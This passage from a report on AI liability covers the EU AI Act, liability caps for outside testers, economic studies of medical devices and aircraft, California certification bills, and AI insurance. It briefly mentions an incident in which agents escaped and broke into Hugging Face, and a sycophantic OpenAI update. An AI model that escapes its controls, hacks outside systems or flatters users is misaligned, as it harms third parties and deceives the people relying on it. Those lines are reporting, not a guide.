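The Commission has a stronger argument about models that were already on the market when the company tested them, because the exclusion ends once a model is on the market. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks from both development and use. The exclusion is most likely to protect a research model that the company never meant to release, such as the most active one in the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission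 planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

Even if the act applies, it leads to fines and orders, not compensation. The product liability directive does not fill this gap, because only people, not companies, can claim under it, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A business hacked by an escaped agent would have to prove fault under national law, which the withdrawn directive was meant to make easier. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of the European Parliament see a legislative gap here. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough.

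### What an outside tester should owe

A tester that runs a dangerous test itself and decides whether the agents can reach the internet should be responsible for any resulting harm, like anyone else who controls a risky activity. But most outside testers examine a model for a few days and write a report, and the developer decides what to do about it.

The tester in the flood example received $200,000. In the earlier illustration, the dangerous advice caused 50 cents of expected harm per user each year. If a court gave the tester 1% of the fault and made it pay only that share, it would owe $5,000 a year with 1 million users and $500,000 with 100 million. Under joint and several liability, it could owe the whole $50 million at 100 million users. The tester's work and fee would be the same in each case, and it would have no say in how many people used the model. A tester facing that risk would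 probably turn down popular models, charge far more, or fill its reports with too many qualifications to be useful.

American courts have faced this problem with accountants. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the accountants had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders. The company was insolvent, and a lender that had relied on the certificate lost its money. New York's highest court ruled that the accountants did not have to pay the lender for negligence alone. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court allowed the lender to pursue a claim of fraud, which could include certifying accounts without a genuine belief in them. Many states have since let a limited group sue for negligence, such as lenders who the accountants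 knew would receive their report.

The rule only partly protects testers because it concerns lost money, and courts more readily allow claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The flooded customer never saw the tester's report, so a similar claim against the tester would be difficult. It would be easier if the insurer had, with the tester's permission, printed "independently tested for safety" beside the chat window.

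A tester should be fully liable for hiding a fault it found or inventing results, since reporting honestly is no harder when the software has more users. Lawmakers could cap its liability for ordinary carelessness. Germany's Commercial Code already sets such a cap for company auditors, at €16 million when the client is a listed company. A cap of ten times the fee would limit the liability of a tester paid $200,000 to $2 million, however many users the software has, and the developer and the insurer would remain liable to the victims. The cap should be high enough that a tester cannot profit from selling undeserved clean reports, especially if developers could use those reports as a defence in court.

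Testers could insure themselves up to the cap, and an insurer might require decent testing methods before selling them a policy. But the insurer would have little past experience to set a price, and one missed fault could produce thousands of claims at once. The developer could instead promise to pay any claims against the tester except those based on dishonesty. That leaves the cost with the company that earns more as use grows, but makes the tester more dependent on the company it is examining.

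Professional licensing would add a penalty that does not depend on money. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products. Engineers would have to show competence and follow technical and ethical standards, and could lose their livelihood for substandard work. The paper's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out for Covid-19, some within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested the tools and judged none ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some.

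Licensing would arguably suit testers even better than engineers. Losing a licence hurts a tester equally whether its client has a thousand users or 100 million, and a licensed tester might find it easier to refuse a client who allows four days for work that needs 20. But a licensing body can punish substandard testing only if the profession agrees on what competent testing is, and AI evaluators have not yet agreed on that.

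## Evidence from other industries on whether liability improves testing

The case for making liability rise with use depends on the assumption that a company facing larger payments will test more. Economists have studied how liability affects manufacturers, medical device firms and the owners of small aircraft. They measured research spending, patents, new products and accidents, so their evidence on testing is indirect.

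### Moderate liability and safer products

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s. Up to a point, firms with higher liability costs, measured by insurance spending, spent more on research relative to their size. At the average liability cost in the sample, liability raised research intensity by 15%, but at very high costs the effect turned negative. The increase showed up more in research on products, where one would look for safer designs, than in research on manufacturing processes.

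This is a snapshot of many firms, so it can't fully separate cause from effect. A firm with a big research budget may launch more novel products and pay higher premiums for that reason.

Later work on medical devices suggests the same. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, cite their earlier finding that device patenting fell in US states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, compared with states that did not. This is presumably because doctors who fear lawsuits want safer devices.

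The 2024 paper, published in a journal in 2026, follows 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 and matches mass lawsuits to the firms' applications to sell new devices. While a case was active, about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for a new device in the category under dispute. Rivals in that category cut back about half as much. Applications in other categories did not fall, and new products recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended.

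Devices that firms introduced during and after litigation had fewer reports of injury and death, and a smaller share of their reported problems involved injury or death. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate harm per use. They also found that firms filed more safety-related patents during litigation, but that filings returned to their earlier level afterwards.

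### When suppliers and manufacturers pull out

Medical implants are a well-documented example of the negative effect that Viscusi and Moore found at very high liability costs. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Large suppliers then began refusing to sell to makers of any kind of implant.

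Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. US firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy polymers elsewhere. Polymer suppliers' own research did not decline, because implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any injuries those devices would have caused.

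Suppose a supplier earns $100,000 a year from an implant maker and runs a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $500 million verdict. Its expected liability is $500,000 a year, five times what it earns, so it has good reason to stop selling. Testing the polymer more carefully would help little if the danger lies in the implant's design. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and their customers are small firms likely to go bankrupt. They give AI as a natural example.

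Withdrawal can also make accidents more common. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, studied small private aircraft in the United States, where manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also pushed some buyers towards homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The estimate depends on attributing most of the fall in sales to liability, but the United States also had a deep recession in the early 1980s.

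Whether withdrawing a product makes people safer depends on what they use instead. If the home insurer stops its chatbot from answering questions about flooded kitchens, customers will be safer if they call an electrician, but not if they ask a worse chatbot.

### When users take more care

In 1994 Congress tried to revive the aircraft industry by ending manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the law to measure how owners and pilots behave once they can no longer sue. A manufacturer can hardly change the design of a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents at that age must come mainly from the people flying it.

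Helland and Tabarrok took 20,000 aircraft from a register of more than 210,000, covering 1982 to 2003. Losing the right to sue reduced the yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of about 0.74%. Aircraft that turned 18 in the years after the law passed showed almost the same drop. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the drop disappeared. A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 showed a drop of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

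Owners retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post about the published version, reports that accidents fell by 13.6% and that pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

The study shows that users who can protect themselves take more care when nobody else will pay. A pilot can do so by staying on the ground at night, whereas a customer with a flooded kitchen can only decide whether to believe the chatbot. The study does not show that less liability makes products safer, because it deliberately held the manufacturers' efforts constant and the law left them liable for the first 18 years.

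### When a company would rather not know

Liability can also discourage testing because, as Ramakrishnan pointed out, claimants can use the results as evidence. Economists have analysed this problem for decades, for example in Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992).

Suppose a $1 million test would reveal the dangerous electrical advice, and fixing it would cost $2 million. Without the fix, 100 million users would together suffer $50 million of harm in a year. If every victim sues, the company's costs depend on what the court asks.

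| Rule | Company tests and repairs | Company does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, judged by what the company knew | $3 million | Nothing |
| Negligence, judged by what reasonable testing would have found | $3 million | $50 million |
| Strict liability | $3 million | $50 million |

Under the first rule, a firm pays least if it does not know about its product's defects. Firms' fear that a record of problems will lead to lawsuits is partly realistic. From 1999 to 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, let makers of about 100 kinds of device file problem reports in summary form, and did not publish the 5.8 million it received. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, while the hidden ones did not. However, people in the industry told them that firms seldom used the programme to hide serious incidents. These conversations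 also suggested that firms worried a redesign would be used as evidence that the old device was defective, which may be why they held back new devices until litigation ended.

Courts could treat a failure to test as negligence in itself, as in the second row, but this works only if they can say how much testing was reasonable and what it would have found, which is hard for a rare fault. A company could also run only the tests that courts usually ask about.

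Another answer is to keep test results out of court. American law already does something similar for medical devices. It generally bars claimants from using manufacturers' mandatory injury reports as evidence, partly so that firms will keep reporting. But keeping test results out of court deprives victims of their best proof that the company knew of the fault. A narrower rule might protect the results only if the company reported the fault to a regulator and repaired it promptly. It might also require the company to keep the old version so that a claimant's experts could test it.

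### Certification as a defence

Fathom, an American nonprofit, proposes that independent bodies certify AI products. A company could volunteer to meet a "heightened standard of care" and then cite its certificate in its defense in a negligence case. Co-founder Andrew Freedman argued in April 2025 that a jury might otherwise have to judge what a developer did and failed to do ten years earlier, Hansen reported for MeriTalk.

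SB 813, a California bill that Fathom sponsored, would originally have given the developer and deployers of a certified product a complete defence against claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) that a company could then notice serious faults in its self-driving cars, deploy them anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed. It also warned that deployers would have a reason not to examine certified products, and that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. Fathom hoped to become a certifier. The bill's Senate sponsor agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence.

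When liability rises with use, it matters a great deal whether certification gives a complete defence or only reduces damages. Suppose certification costs $1 million a year and expected liability is 50 cents per user. With a complete defence, a company with 100 million users would pay $1 million instead of $50 million, and would still pay $1 million if its users doubled. If certification only reduced damages by a fifth, the company would expect to pay $40 million in damages. It would still save $9 million after paying for the certificate, and would keep a strong reason to look for faults that the certifier had missed.

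Medical devices offer a precedent for the stronger version. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review were exempt from state-law claims about the features the FDA had reviewed. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over those devices then fell relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices. But the FDA is a public agency that reviews substantial evidence about each device, whereas SB 813 would have relied on private certifiers. An AI company can also change its product the day after certification.

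SB 813 stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to try again in several states with a different kind of legal protection. The version that lawmakers considered in July 2026 set up a state commission to write voluntary standards for auditors. The summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists no defence against liability. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September, along with one that creates a register of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. So California has the beginnings of a certification system without the legal protection that was meant to attract companies to it.

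### How a premium could rise with use

Insurance could turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a yearly premium. The home insurer would buy its liability cover from another company, called a carrier. If one user in a million suffers a $500,000 injury each year, the carrier would expect to pay 50 cents per user. That part of the premium would rise in proportion to the number of users, and the carrier would add something for expenses and profit.

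An insurer with no past claims data might base its premium on the highest failure rate that the tests don't rule out. After 300,000 tests without a failure, that rate (the zero-failure bound) is 10 in a million, and the premium would be $5 per user. After 3 million tests without a failure, the premium would be 50 cents. If each test costs $1, the additional 2.7 million tests would pay for themselves within a year for a chatbot with more than 600,000 users. A company with 100,000 users would save only $450,000, so it would not run them. Companies with more users would therefore have more reason to test, which is close to what advocates of scaled liability want, provided the tests resemble real use and the graders recognise dangerous answers.

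Carriers can offer this price only if claims are mostly independent. Suppose a carrier covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. It will pay about $100 million every year, give or take about $10 million. If all 10,000 use the same model and one fault hits them all, the carrier pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but few carriers could survive the bad year. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes an executive at the broker Aon who thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in one widely used model.

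### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Many carriers have responded by trying to exclude AI from their policies. By late 2025 AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked US state regulators for permission to exclude it from standard liability policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion immediately. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims such as defamation. If the home insurer's own policy contained this exclusion, its carrier could refuse to pay for the electric shock.

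Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers now state that they cover security failures caused by AI, but often with low limits. A $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some carriers also exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers at once, the kind of harm that wide use makes possible.

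Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk sits in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Jones Day thinks that many of these policies should still pay (*"A-Eye" On Coverage*, 2026). Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would recommend other carriers to clients facing such exclusions.

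A few companies sell insurance designed for AI. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. In the electricity example, 100 million users would use up that amount in an average year. The head of Testudo, a British firm that insures AI, said that the billions of dollars of cover the largest developers would buy "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". These policies still come closest to putting a price on testing, because insurers often set their terms by running simulations to see how often a model makes mistakes.

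The Hugging Face break-in shows how the older policies might divide a loss. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, suggests that the victim's cyber policy may well pay, because such policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever carries it out. The company running the agents is less likely to be covered, because its professional liability policy will generally pay only if somebody alleges a wrongful act by the company, and such an act is hard to identify when the agents acted on their own.

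### From implants and aircraft to chatbots

Software changes much faster than the products in these studies. Device lawsuits lasted about seven years, while OpenAI released four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. By the time a court ruled on a chatbot, its developer would probably have replaced it many times. The safer devices that followed litigation are therefore weak evidence about AI, and liability would have to work mainly through the payments a company expects, before release, to make later. The evidence for that effect comes from Viscusi and Moore's study of manufacturers at one point in time and the study of malpractice laws. Both are encouraging but old, and neither covers products that change after sale.

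Software can spread so quickly that a company's liability could also jump past the moderate range where it seemed to help. A medical device reaches patients one operation at a time, so early claims can warn the maker while most of the harm is still avoidable. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached every user in about a day. A fault that spread that fast could take a small company from no claims to bankruptcy in a week.

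The aircraft law freed manufacturers from claims over planes that they had built decades earlier and no longer controlled. The argument for such a cut-off hardly applies to a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, because the company can repair or withdraw the chatbot at any time. The argument is stronger for a developer that has published its model's weights and can't recall the copies, though the developer chose to publish them.

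Implants are probably the closest comparison, since a model developer also supplies a general-purpose ingredient to many small companies whose products it did not design. But DuPont could only sell its polymer or refuse to sell it, while a developer can keep the customer and train the model to refuse certain subjects, such as the safe dose of a medicine. A refused answer is a smaller loss than a heart valve that is never developed, and researchers would find it harder to measure because it doesn't appear in patent data.
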